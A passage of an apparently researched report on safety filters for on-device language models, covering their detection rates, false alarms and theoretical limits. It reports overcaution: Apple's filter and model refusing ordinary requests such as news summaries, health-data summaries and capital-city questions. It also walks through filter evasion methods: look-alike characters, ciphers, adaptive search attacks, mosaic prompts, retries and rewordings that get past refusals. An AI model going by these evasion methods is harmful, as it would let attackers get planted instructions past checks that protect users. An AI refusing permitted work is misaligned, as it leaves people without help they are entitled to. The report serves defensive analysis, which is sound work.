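ServiceNow tested its own product, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The differences among the other filters are more informative, because they show that a filter's size matters less than what its developers trained it to detect. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are designed to detect harmful content and miss most attacks, although they have about 100 times as many parameters as Prompt Guard 2, which is designed to detect attacks and misses nearly all harmful content.

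Prompt Guard 2 could easily fit on a phone, but its false positive rate of 17% is high. If a phone checked 1,000 emails and one contained an attack, the filter would have a 77% chance of catching it and would wrongly flag about 170 others. The false positive rate may be lower for real email, since the tests include harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

On ServiceNow's private collection of agent workflows, which are long records of a model using tools, Prompt Guard 2 detected 75% of the attacks but also flagged 71% of the harmless records. Its limit of 512 tokens at a time may partly explain the false alarms, because ServiceNow split longer records into pieces and used the highest score from any piece. If each piece independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a record of 24 pieces would have a 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, chance of at least one. A phone that used a small filter on long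 documents would face the same problem.

Prompt Guard 2 targets a limited group of attacks. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta designed it to detect explicit jailbreak techniques, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions and text that imitates a model's internal markers. Such attacks tend to reuse the same wording, which makes them easier for a small classifier to learn.

### Altered characters

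Hackett and colleagues tested ways to evade six injection and jailbreak detectors in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025). Some of their methods changed the characters in a word but left it readable to a person. These methods included replacing letters with numbers or similar-looking letters from other alphabets, adding accents or spaces, inserting invisible characters, and turning text upside down.

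These changes exploit a difference in training between the filter and the language model. An altered word, like the reversed text in RSAC's attack, may break into tokens that were rare in the filter's training data. A larger model has usually been trained on far more odd text and may still interpret the word correctly. Apple's SMS filter for Indian English had a similar weakness to invisible characters.

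One of the six detectors was Microsoft's Prompt Shield, part of Azure AI Content Safety, the cloud service on which Microsoft modelled the Windows filter. The service uses one set of classifiers to check for hate and violence, and Prompt Shield to check for jailbreaks and injections, but Microsoft's guide to moderation on Windows describes only the content categories.

Ordinary code can undo many of these changes before the filter runs by deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters. The language model must also receive the cleaned text instead of the attacker's version. The cleaning must not damage legitimate writing, since accents change the meaning of words in many languages and some scripts need invisible characters. ServiceNow instead added typing errors and number substitutions to AprielGuard's training examples, which helps with the variations its developers anticipated.

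### Attacks designed for the filter

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that good results on fixed tests are weak evidence that a defence will withstand adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

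Four of the defences were filters. The researchers tested these with a search in which a language model proposed changes to the attack text. After each attempt, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score, kept the more promising versions and changed them again. To succeed, the text had to get past the filter and make the model behind it carry out the attacker's task.

The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, a commercial cloud product. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, another small classifier. The team also ran a public competition with over 500 participants, whose entries defeated all four filters.

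Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine step that some office policy required before the user's task could continue. They contained no threats or orders to ignore instructions. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block many real messages from employers and banks. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also tested two defences of the kind vendors build into the model or its prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign trains a model to resist injections. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the search 96%. Apple trains its model to rank instructions above prompts, which has a similar aim and so may fail in a similar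 way, but Nasr and colleagues didn't test it.

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that a real attacker may lack. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and their search used a score for how close each attempt came to succeeding. Apple's guardrail error includes no such score, which makes a search slower but doesn't prevent it. RSAC's adaptive attack on Apple's model succeeded 76% of the time.

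Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers. CyCraft's results for fixed jailbreaks are consistent with that.

### Applying the results to closed systems

Some of the open models are related to those that vendors ship. Nakka and colleagues describe Phi Silica as a derivative of Phi-3-mini, and Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4. The Phi-3 and Gemma families were among the more resistant in Wang and colleagues' tests. Plain requests succeeded on the two versions of Phi-3-mini 14% and 17% of the time. But Microsoft may have changed the safety training when it adapted the model, and Wang and colleagues tested Gemma versions only up to Gemma 3. None of the 59 models is an open relative of Apple's models.

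Because training matters more than size, the success rate for one model with 3 billion parameters poorly predicts the rate for another. Kaya's experiment shows that even two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently. Test results for Gemma 4 on a desktop may therefore not match those for Gemini Nano 4 on a phone, even if Google started from identical weights.

The laboratory results also concern separate parts, while a phone runs the filter and the model together. Wang and colleagues measured the models without outside filters before they added defences. A phone could therefore do better than the open models. It could also do worse, for example if an app gives the model a stranger's email and a tool for sending mail, neither of which their tests included.

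Testing the shipped systems directly would take fairly little work. A researcher could send the same 70 questions through AICore on three Android phones, one for each generation of Gemini Nano in use. They could also send the questions to Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano, which runs without AICore's filters, and estimate how much of the protection comes from the model itself, provided the two versions were similar enough to compare.

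## Theoretical limits of filtering text

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated all four filters they tested, but that doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to prove that some failures are unavoidable. Some of their arguments concern the meaning of a text, which its wording may not reveal. Others concern computing power, because a filter usually has much less of it than the model it guards.

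### Text that hides its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules from semantic ones. A syntactic rule bans particular strings, such as the phrases in Apple's overrides, and ordinary code can apply it without error. A semantic rule bans a meaning, such as instructions for tax fraud, whatever the wording.

Some semantic rules are impossible to apply without error. Suppose a vendor wants to block any code that would delete the user's files, and has a checker that always recognizes such code. For any harmless program *P*, someone could write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files only if *P* finishes, so the checker's result would show whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist. Rice's theorem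 extends the argument to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have finite memory and limits on answer length, so they give another argument that works for short texts. If a text is forbidden, any reversible encoding of it, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, should be forbidden too whenever the recipient can decode it. But for any permitted answer, such as a weather report, some reversible encoding turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. If the model can apply any encoding the user describes, and the filter has no information about which encodings the user knows, the filter can't rule out that any given answer encodes a forbidden text, so it must block every answer or none.

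This proof allows encodings that no attacker would use. To pair a forbidden text with a particular weather report, the attacker would already need to have the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to choose a general encoding before knowing the answer. A simple cipher produces text that looks like gibberish, which a filter could block along with some legitimate text. The model must also be able to carry out the encoding. The proof covers only filters that inspect the answer without the request, and a filter that reads both might notice the instruction to encode.

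The right-to-left override in RSAC's attack is a practical example of such an encoding, with the phone's display software doing the decoding.

### Harmful answers from harmless parts

A user can also divide a forbidden request into permitted ones, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their example is a request for a program that secretly records what someone types. The user asks in separate conversations for an email inviting people to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each has legitimate uses, and the filter never receives all three together.

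Even if a filter permits only the answers "yes" and "no", the user can still ask for the forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 100 characters would take 800 requests, provided the model answered consistently and correctly.

Splitting a forbidden question into smaller ones works only if the user knows how the answers fit together. Someone who asks only for letters of the alphabet learns nothing. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) automates some of this work with a second language model, which splits the question, collects the guarded model's answers and combines them. The paper also proposes limiting how much forbidden information the answers may leak in total, and finds that a stricter limit makes the model less useful.

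A cloud provider could look for related requests from the same account. To protect privacy, AICore keeps no record of earlier requests, so its filters can't compare a new request with previous ones, which makes this attack harder to detect.

An email's sender can't hold a series of conversations with the model, but may be able to combine harmless steps through an app's tools. In the mail app, finding an invoice and sending a message are both ordinary tool calls, but doing one after the other for a stranger is harmful.

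### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit that depends on the difference in computing power between the filter and the model. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot access the model's weights while in use. They also require the filter to accept nearly all innocent prompts, because it could otherwise succeed by blocking everything.

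Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little time to make but a long time to solve. The solution is

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder at each step. With *r* = 2, *n* = 33 and *t* = 5, the steps give 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. They multiply 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, divide 2⁵ = 32 by 20 to get a remainder of 12, and calculate 2¹² mod 33, which is also 4. The shortcut saves little here, but with a *t* of one billion it replaces a billion squarings with a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe that a solver who doesn't know the primes must do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

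The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution as the key.
2. The attacker disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as random digits. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely words, so the attacker uses these digits to generate an innocent prompt, such as a request for a poem.
3. The filter receives the request for a poem. To distinguish it from a real one, the filter would have to solve the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.
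4. The model works backwards from the wording to recover the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the forbidden request and answers it.

Ball and colleagues construct a model that does the last step, which no ordinary model would do, and they admit that its behaviour may seem contrived. They argue that an outside filter should work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. They also mention a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people considered theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

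The proof in the 2025 preprint is more relevant to a regulator who must filter an unknown company's model than to Apple, Google or Microsoft. A vendor that makes both the model and the filter needs the filter to work only for its own model, and it can use the model's weights to design it. The proof would become more relevant to vendors if someone tampered with the model. The preprint also shows that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even much more powerful filters fail.

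The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2026), also covers output filters. Such a filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, because the harm may appear only through a process that takes longer than the filter can run. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

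The theorem shows that a much weaker filter fails for some models. It does not show that a weaker filter fails for every model, or that a filter of equal strength would succeed, so it does not fully support Ball and colleagues' conclusion that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability.

### From the puzzle to a simple cipher

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes how Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues turned the idea into a working attack. Fairoze told the magazine that they "didn't really use any actual cryptography." They encoded forbidden requests with a cipher that replaces each letter with another, then told the model to decode the text and respond to it. The attack worked on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

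Ball and colleagues tested similar encodings on two open filters, using 1,097 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share that each filter let through.

| Encoding | Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) | ShieldGemma (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 79% |
| ASCII codes | 66% | 78% |
| Caesar cipher | 88% | 92% |
| Morse code | 81% | 87% |
| Letter substitution | 81% | 92% |
| Unicode codes | 78% | 88% |

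The encodings helped prompts get past the filters, except for ASCII codes against ShieldGemma. But the table doesn't show how often a model could decode the prompts that got through. Ball and colleagues checked this with only two examples on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large cloud model.

The results without encoding also show that computing power isn't the only problem. Llama Guard was more than twice the size of one of the models the filters protected, which had 3 billion parameters, but it still let through a third of the plain-text jailbreaks.

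### What the proofs leave open

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce every possible string, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it is forbidden. Without such an algorithm, every filter makes infinitely many errors. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run, and adds that no finite blacklist can cover all dangerous programs.

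A filter that errs on infinitely many texts can still err very rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues imagine a list of permitted texts that together account for, say, 99.9% of what a model writes. A filter that passed only these texts would never let a forbidden one through, and it would wrongly block at most one answer in a thousand. Nobody knows how to write such a list for a real model, but the proof doesn't rule it out. If answers have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, so a perfect filter exists in principle. These theorems therefore can't be used to predict how often a phone's filter will fail.

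*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes broader claims. Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* presents the result as proof that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can defeat them.

Vassilev's proof shows that no checker can verify every true statement of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". This doesn't establish that every filter must miss some malicious prompts, because a filter can block a prompt without computing the length of such programs. For example, a rule against every prompt containing a certain word blocks infinitely many prompts and never misses one. NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting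 the damage from attacks that succeed, so that finding a weakness takes more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible even without the proof.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a limit to filtering by experiment. As they gave their filters more computing power, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful answers with a keyword rule. If the rule counted some harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate would stay above zero even with a perfect filter.

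Rules about actions are easier to enforce exactly than rules about text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. A confirmation step in the mail app is one such monitor.

### When the guarded model is small

The computing argument is weaker on a phone. In Ball and colleagues' proof, a puzzle that takes *t* steps to solve typically stays hidden only from filters that can do fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were ½, a puzzle of a million steps would be certain to defeat only filters limited to fewer than a thousand. Apple's text filter has about 300 million parameters and its smaller language model has 3 billion, so the model does roughly ten times as much work per token it reads, far less than the thousandfold difference in this example.

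The difference in computation between the model and a classifier grows when the model writes, because the model repeats its computation for every new token, while a classifier can check the whole text in one pass. The model could use those extra steps to decode a message. But if it writes the decoded request into its answer, the output filter can inspect that request.

A small model is also less able to follow the attacker's instructions. It is unlikely to square numbers hundreds of digits long without mistakes, and it may fail even at a simple cipher. An app that gives the model a tool for running code could remove this obstacle.

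Other attacks, such as RSAC's reversed text, don't need a capable model. More computing power also doesn't help a filter much with messages like the invoice request, which are harmful only because the user hasn't authorized them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested such a case with pairs of professional emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the sender claimed an authorization that the user hadn't given. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which received only the emails, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

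Small models process instructions and data together, as large ones do. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in any model that represents instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them. The argument doesn't depend on the model's size, and it doesn't rule out defences that make attacks less likely.

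### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can block more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and it blocks 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. It then blocks 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so about 91% of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
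|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks (8.7%) are correct. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, with the filter still catching 95% of attacks. At the 1% rate, someone whose apps send 50 prompts a day would get a false alarm about every two days.

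Real detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that scored 0.879 on the same scale from chance to perfect. When 2% of the records contained attacks, the detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

The false positive rate also depends on what people write about. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with excellent results on its standard test wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless texts they gave it on security-related subjects. They chose these texts to provoke errors, so the rate for ordinary email should be lower. But someone who works in computer security might see many more false alarms than most people.

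The 95% detection rate is even less stable, because attackers can change their wording. Amer and colleagues give *ασλ* as a lower bound on the expected loss per use, where *α* is the share of uses that come from attackers, *σ* is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and *λ* is the smallest loss such an output causes. In the example, *σ* is 5% if every attack that passes the filter produces a forbidden output. If attackers share a wording that always works, *σ* rises to 100% and the bound becomes 20 times as large, even though the filter's results on everyone else's prompts haven't changed.

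The filter is still useful against people who don't make that effort. Without it, all 1,000 attacks would reach the model instead of 50.

### Two filters that fail together

A second filter seems to solve much of the problem. If each filter misses 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get past both. Of 1,000 attacks, that is two or three, instead of the 50 that would get past one filter.

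Now suppose that 4% of attacks use an encoding that neither filter can read. Each filter still misses 5% overall, since it also misses about 1% of the remaining attacks. Together they miss the whole 4% and about 0.01% more, so 40 of the 1,000 attacks get through. If every attacker adopts the encoding, all 1,000 attacks get through.

The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the other, together they block 1.99%, or about 19,900 of the 999,000. Adding the second filter would then stop ten more attacks but nearly double the number of false alarms.

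Filters with different designs may share a weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that several injection detectors responded to harmful subject matter rather than the structure of an injection. Placing an injection in harmless content lowered their scores or kept them from rising. A detector that used a generative language model as a judge failed in the same way and could also follow instructions in the text it was judging.

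On Apple's devices, the input and output filters inspect different texts, which should help when a harmless-looking prompt produces an openly offensive answer. However, RSAC's reversed text got past both filters. A check that decoded the text first, or a rule that limited the app's actions, would be more likely to stop attacks that both filters miss.

### Memory, battery and delay

Ball and colleagues explain that even cloud companies keep their filters much smaller than their main models, partly because large filters would add delay and cost. Phones have less memory for filters. At four bits per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter filter such as Llama Guard 2 would take up 4 GB, half the memory of a standard iPhone 17. A server can use one copy in memory for thousands of customers, but each phone needs its own copy, which is idle most of the time and must either stay in memory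 or load again when an app needs it.

Energy use is also harder to justify on a phone, where filtering drains the owner's battery, than in the cloud, where the company pays for the electricity. The computation needed to check a text grows roughly with the number of parameters and the length of the text. An 8-billion-parameter filter would therefore need more than twice as much computation to read an email as the 3-billion-parameter model it guards. In the example with one attack per thousand prompts, 99.9% of the filter's computation would go into checking harmless text.

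Delay limits the filter's size too. LiteLMGuard, with 15 million parameters, takes 135 milliseconds to run on phones. If delay grew in proportion to size, a filter as large as the main version of Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters, would take about 0.8 seconds on the same phones. Faster chips or software could reduce this, but a long email would need several passes. Meta also offers a version of Prompt Guard 2 with 22 million parameters (*Beyond Pattern Matching*, 2026). Pattern rules are faster still but easier to evade. A server can run several filters at once on separate chips, whereas a phone's filters share the same few processors with its language model and other apps.

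A phone could save power by running a small filter on every text and a larger model only on the texts the filter flags. In the example, the larger model would check 10,940 of the million prompts, or about 1.1%. The larger model could be the phone's own language model, which is often already in memory. The second check would remove some of the 9,990 false alarms, but it couldn't catch the 50 attacks the small filter missed. The language model would also have to read the suspicious text, which might contain an instruction to declare the text safe.

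## What developers and app surveys report from use

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts would give a frequent user a false alarm every couple of days. Apple, Google and Microsoft don't appear to publish how often their on-device filters block harmless prompts or miss attacks. Most public evidence about false positives therefore comes from app developers' complaints. Nearly all of it concerns Apple, whose staff answer questions on a public forum, so it isn't enough to tell whether Google's or Microsoft's filters make fewer mistakes.

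Developers' posts can't be used to estimate how often Apple's filters err, because developers whose apps work have little reason to post, and the percentages in the complaints are rough impressions from a developer's own testing. But a post that gives the exact prompt and system version is good evidence that a particular error happened, and other developers can try the same prompt.

### Harmless text that the filter blocked

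The worst period was July 2025, when Apple released the third beta of iOS 26. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, one developer listed pairs of prompts that differed only in the place they named. The model gave the population of New York, but the filter blocked the same question about Sweden. Another developer, in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, couldn't get the capital of France, although the model answered the same question for the fictional Gondor and Westeros.

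Apple's sample trip-planning app failed on every itinerary until developers removed an example trip to Japan from its prompt. The filter reacted to more than country names, blocking a question about the size of New York but allowing one about its area in square miles. Apple fixed many of these errors in the next beta and, according to one developer, listed the problem in its release notes as a bug.

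Other complaints involve subjects that a filter might reasonably treat as sensitive. The developer of a news reader found that the filter rejected many political stories from mainstream outlets such as Politico, and any article about someone dying. Another developer, testing an app with personal journal entries, got an error on one about a violent crime against a friend. The filter may have correctly detected mentions of violence in these texts, but summarizing a report of violence isn't the same as encouraging it.

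The most serious case involves one sec, an app that interrupts people when they open social media and asks them to talk through their reasons. According to its developer, many users have ADHD or struggle with their mental health. The app uses Apple's model to assess whether the user appears to be in deep distress and, if so, shows a banner with crisis support. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer reports that the user's words often trigger the model's guardrails. The app then gets an error instead of an assessment, so it can't offer help to someone who may need it.

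The app uses guided generation, so the permissive setting wouldn't help. The developer asked Apple for more specific errors, and Apple's staff replied that they were investigating. The app could show the banner after every guardrail error, but it would offer crisis support to people who had only mentioned politics. An error that identified self-harm as the category would solve much of the problem.

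### Refusals by the model

Loosening the filter doesn't help when the model itself declines to answer. Developers reported more of these refusals after Apple released version 26.4. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, the developer of an app that builds dashboards from web articles said the model now rejected almost every topic, including "MIT Innovation". Another developer, in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, saw refusals rise from nearly zero to about 30% of requests. That developer blamed the safety classifier, but this error type indicates a refusal by the model. Apple also replaced the on-device model in 26.4, so the new model's training is a more likely cause.

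An Apple employee suggested giving the model a clear role in the developer's instructions, such as a newsroom expert who helps people understand articles. The approach relies on the model being trained to give instructions priority over prompts. It may reduce refusals, but the employee said only that it "sometimes helps".

The developer of a health app reported on Apple's forum that two of its features failed on the second beta of iOS 27, although the same code and prompts had worked on the same phone under iOS 26. The app summarized users' own glucose readings and menstrual cycles. The developer suspected that medical terms such as "progesterone" and "diabetes" triggered the refusals, but doesn't mention testing the prompts without them. A second developer, running a journaling app on both systems, also found that the new model refused legitimate prompts the old one accepted.

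Some refusals come from faults in the model rather than safety restrictions. In *Foundation Models are broken in iOS 27 Beta*, a developer using the fourth beta asked the model to describe a unicorn. The model refused unless the app also supplied instructions, and then tried to call a tool that didn't exist. Apple's staff called this a known problem with the model and recommended telling it not to call any tools.

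A guardrail error can have a cause unrelated to the text being checked. *How to fix guardRailViolationError with Foundation Models on XCode 26* (2025) describes one that occurred because the model's files were missing. The solution came from a Stack Overflow answer by another developer, whose Mac was set to US English and Siri to Australian English. The model's files began to download only after that developer switched Siri to US English. Counting every guardrail error as a false positive would therefore overestimate how often the filter misjudges text.

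The main reports compare as follows.

| App or task | System | What stopped the request |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | iOS 26 betas | Filter |
| Detecting a user's distress | iOS 26 | Filter |
| Dashboards from web articles | iOS 26.4 | Model |
| Summaries of health data | iOS 27 beta 2 | Model |
| Questions about a snooker player named Trump | iOS 27 beta | Filter |
| Explanations of songs | iOS 27.0, Private Cloud Compute | Filter, mostly on output |
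| Facts about shipwrecks | macOS 27.0.1, Private Cloud Compute | Filter, on input or output |

### Whether iOS 27 reduced the problem

Apple says in *Foundation Models updates*, its change log for developers, that the guardrails in version 26.4 are less likely to block harmless content. In *What's new in the Foundation Models framework*, a talk at Apple's developer conference, Hornberger and Li (2026) promised further improvements in iOS 27. Neither source gives a false positive rate from before or after the changes.

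The complaints continued between those two releases. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests from a published app began triggering the filter around the release of 26.5. The same requests had worked a couple of weeks earlier, and the developer learned of the problem from users. Apple staff asked for a bug report.

The reports from the finished version of iOS 27 mostly concern Private Cloud Compute, so they provide little evidence about the on-device filters. One developer, in a post that appears in Apple's list of forum threads, described an app that explains what songs are about. The developer reported that the cloud system blocked explanations of Elton John's "Tiny Dancer" and several other well-known songs, usually after the model had begun to write. It blocked one request and allowed an identical one 52 seconds later. An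 unchanged output filter can treat identical requests differently because the model may word its answer differently each time.

The developer extracting facts about shipwrecks ran a more careful test. The system refused pages about sunken warships but answered correctly about a ship lost in a cyclone, which suggests the filter was reacting to the military subject. None of 14 retries succeeded, but guided generation returned correct facts for four of six blocked requests.

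Both developers also tried Apple's on-device model with the permissive setting. It answered the song prompts. It never refused the shipwreck prompts either, but it made up facts about the wrecks. Neither developer reports a test with the default guardrails, the ones Apple says it improved. The snooker and health reports come from betas, and Apple may have fixed those problems before the release. It is therefore unclear whether iOS 27 reduced false positives on the device.

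Someone with several iPhones could find out by sending the same few hundred prompts to versions 26.3, 26.4 and 27. The set should also include harmful prompts, because Apple could reduce false positives simply by making the filter less strict.

### How false positives weaken security

Most of the fixes available to a developer with a broken app remove some protection. The simplest is the permissive setting, which Apple's staff called their "#1 workaround" for news summaries. News summaries also give attackers an easy way to plant text, since anyone can publish a web page. An app that loosens its filter to handle reports of murders may also display an insult or threat that an attacker has hidden in an article.

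Developers also share wordings that get past refusals. One recommends telling the model that it is a data extractor converting text to another format, and believes this bypasses the classifier. Another solved a problem in a mail app by asking the model to summarize "the text" instead of "the content". These rewordings are legitimate, but they also show attackers which small changes affect the result.

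Automatic retries reduce refusals but can also help attackers. The developer who saw 30% of requests refused found that about 80% of the refusals succeeded on a retry with a slightly different temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. One round of retries would reduce the failures from 30% to about 6%. But an app that retries every refusal also retries an attacker's text. If the model refuses a planted instruction 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴) if the app retries up to three times.

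Developers can also switch to another model, an option discussed in three forum posts. The developer testing journal entries was considering a downloaded model as a fallback for blocked text, and another had already moved the affected features to a custom model after 26.4. A third found the on-device model unusable because of its guardrails but thought it wasteful to ship a copy of Mistral or Qwen, two families of open models, with every app. Three posts are too few to establish a trend.

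iOS 27 makes switching easier. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, Apple's engineers recommended trying the built-in model first. They added that an app can bundle its own model and use it through the same framework by changing one or two lines of code. Apple documents its guardrails as part of its own model, so the developer would probably have to supply any filter for the replacement. The safety training of small open models varies widely, as Wang and colleagues found, and an app's developer may not have tested it.

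Using an unfiltered model only as a fallback can still be risky, because the app then sends it exactly the texts that Apple's filter flagged as unsafe, including real attacks as well as false positives. An attacker who knew about the fallback could include a word that reliably triggers the filter, so that the app passes the whole message to the weaker model. Showing the user the original text without a summary would be safer.

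These remedies matter less for the invoice request, which a content filter would probably allow anyway. The larger risk in that attack is that the replacement model has the same tools but follows planted instructions more readily. False positives can also help an attacker directly. If the mail app can't summarize messages that contain certain words, a sender can prevent a summary by including one.

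### Restrictions in Android apps

Developers who add their own model also have to protect it. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined how well Android developers do this. They collected 181 apps that use language models, mainly by searching Google's app store and using a classifier to find likely descriptions, then tried to bypass the limits each developer had set. They assumed an attacker who controls the phone, can alter the app, and can read and change its network traffic.

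The researchers got past at least one restriction in 127 of the 181 apps (70%).

| Restriction | Apps that had it | Apps where the researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Number or length of requests | 139 | 105 |
| Harmful content | 120 | 98 |
| Confidential instructions or data | 79 | 54 |
| Permitted topics | 46 | 28 |

The researchers got past the content restrictions mostly with published jailbreaks. Many of the other attacks did not involve tricking the model. For example, of the 68 apps that limited request length, 63 enforced the limit only in the on-screen text box, so the researchers could send longer requests straight to the server.

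The researchers then built a tool, also called LM-Scout, that looks for such weaknesses automatically. It searches an app's code for the keys that give access to commercial models. If that fails, it operates the app as a user would, asks the model for the capitals of three countries, and looks for the question and answer in the network traffic. It then writes a program that sends requests to the model without the app.

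The tool succeeded on 120 of 2,950 apps (4%). This is a low estimate, because the tool often failed to find the screen where the user talks to the model. When the researchers found that screen by hand for 40 apps, the tool succeeded on 18 more. Some of the 2,950 apps may also not have used a language model, because the classifier chose them by their descriptions.

Ibrahim and colleagues trace the problem to missing tools for Android developers, badly designed code libraries and unsafe examples. All 22 keyboard apps that used one company's library were vulnerable, often because their developers had copied sample code with the access key written into it. The researchers contacted the affected developers, who then improved the security of 16 apps. One developer ignored the warning for months and replied only after an attack had cost the company money.

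Almost all of this evidence concerns remote models. Ibrahim and colleagues give no total for apps with local models. They mention two whose developer instructions they couldn't extract, and describe a digital companion app that may be one of those two. Standard jailbreaks failed on the app's small model, but the researchers got past its limits on topics and languages by first gaining the trust of the character it was playing. The 120 automatic successes must all involve remote models, because the tool looks for keys to online services or for network traffic. The test phone, a Pixel 3a, was too old to run Gemini Nano, so the study can't have tested Google's shared model.

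The 70% figure shouldn't be applied to on-device models, because a local model has no access key to steal and no bill for the developer to pay. The main recommendation, to enforce every restriction on a server, doesn't help when the model runs on the phone.

One finding probably does apply to a model that a developer bundles with an app. Eight of the 181 apps sent each request to a separate moderation model. In four of these, the app received the verdict and decided whether to contact the main model, so the researchers bypassed the check by contacting the main model directly. If an app contained both the filter and the model, the phone's owner could similarly alter the app to ignore the filter. Apple's system doesn't let an app separate the filters from the model.

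This weakness doesn't directly help an attacker who can only email the victim, because the attacker can't alter the app on the victim's phone. But the attacker does benefit if the developer has loosened or removed the filter for everyone.

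## How a fix reaches a local model and a cloud model

Suppose a researcher finds a wording that makes a mail app's model forward invoices to strangers. If the model runs in the cloud, the operator updates the software on its own servers, and every customer's next request goes to the corrected version. If the model runs on phones, the vendor has to prepare a fix for each model version and chip still in use, and the wording keeps working on each phone until that phone downloads and installs the fix.

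### Repair and monitoring in the cloud

A cloud operator can send a small share of requests to the corrected version first, compare the results, and switch back within minutes if something goes wrong. But FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of a guide to AI risks for financial firms, warns that a provider's updates can change a model's behaviour without notice if customers can't pin a version, meaning keep using it after a new one comes out. Pinning delays fixes to the model itself, but the operator can still put a new filter in front of it.

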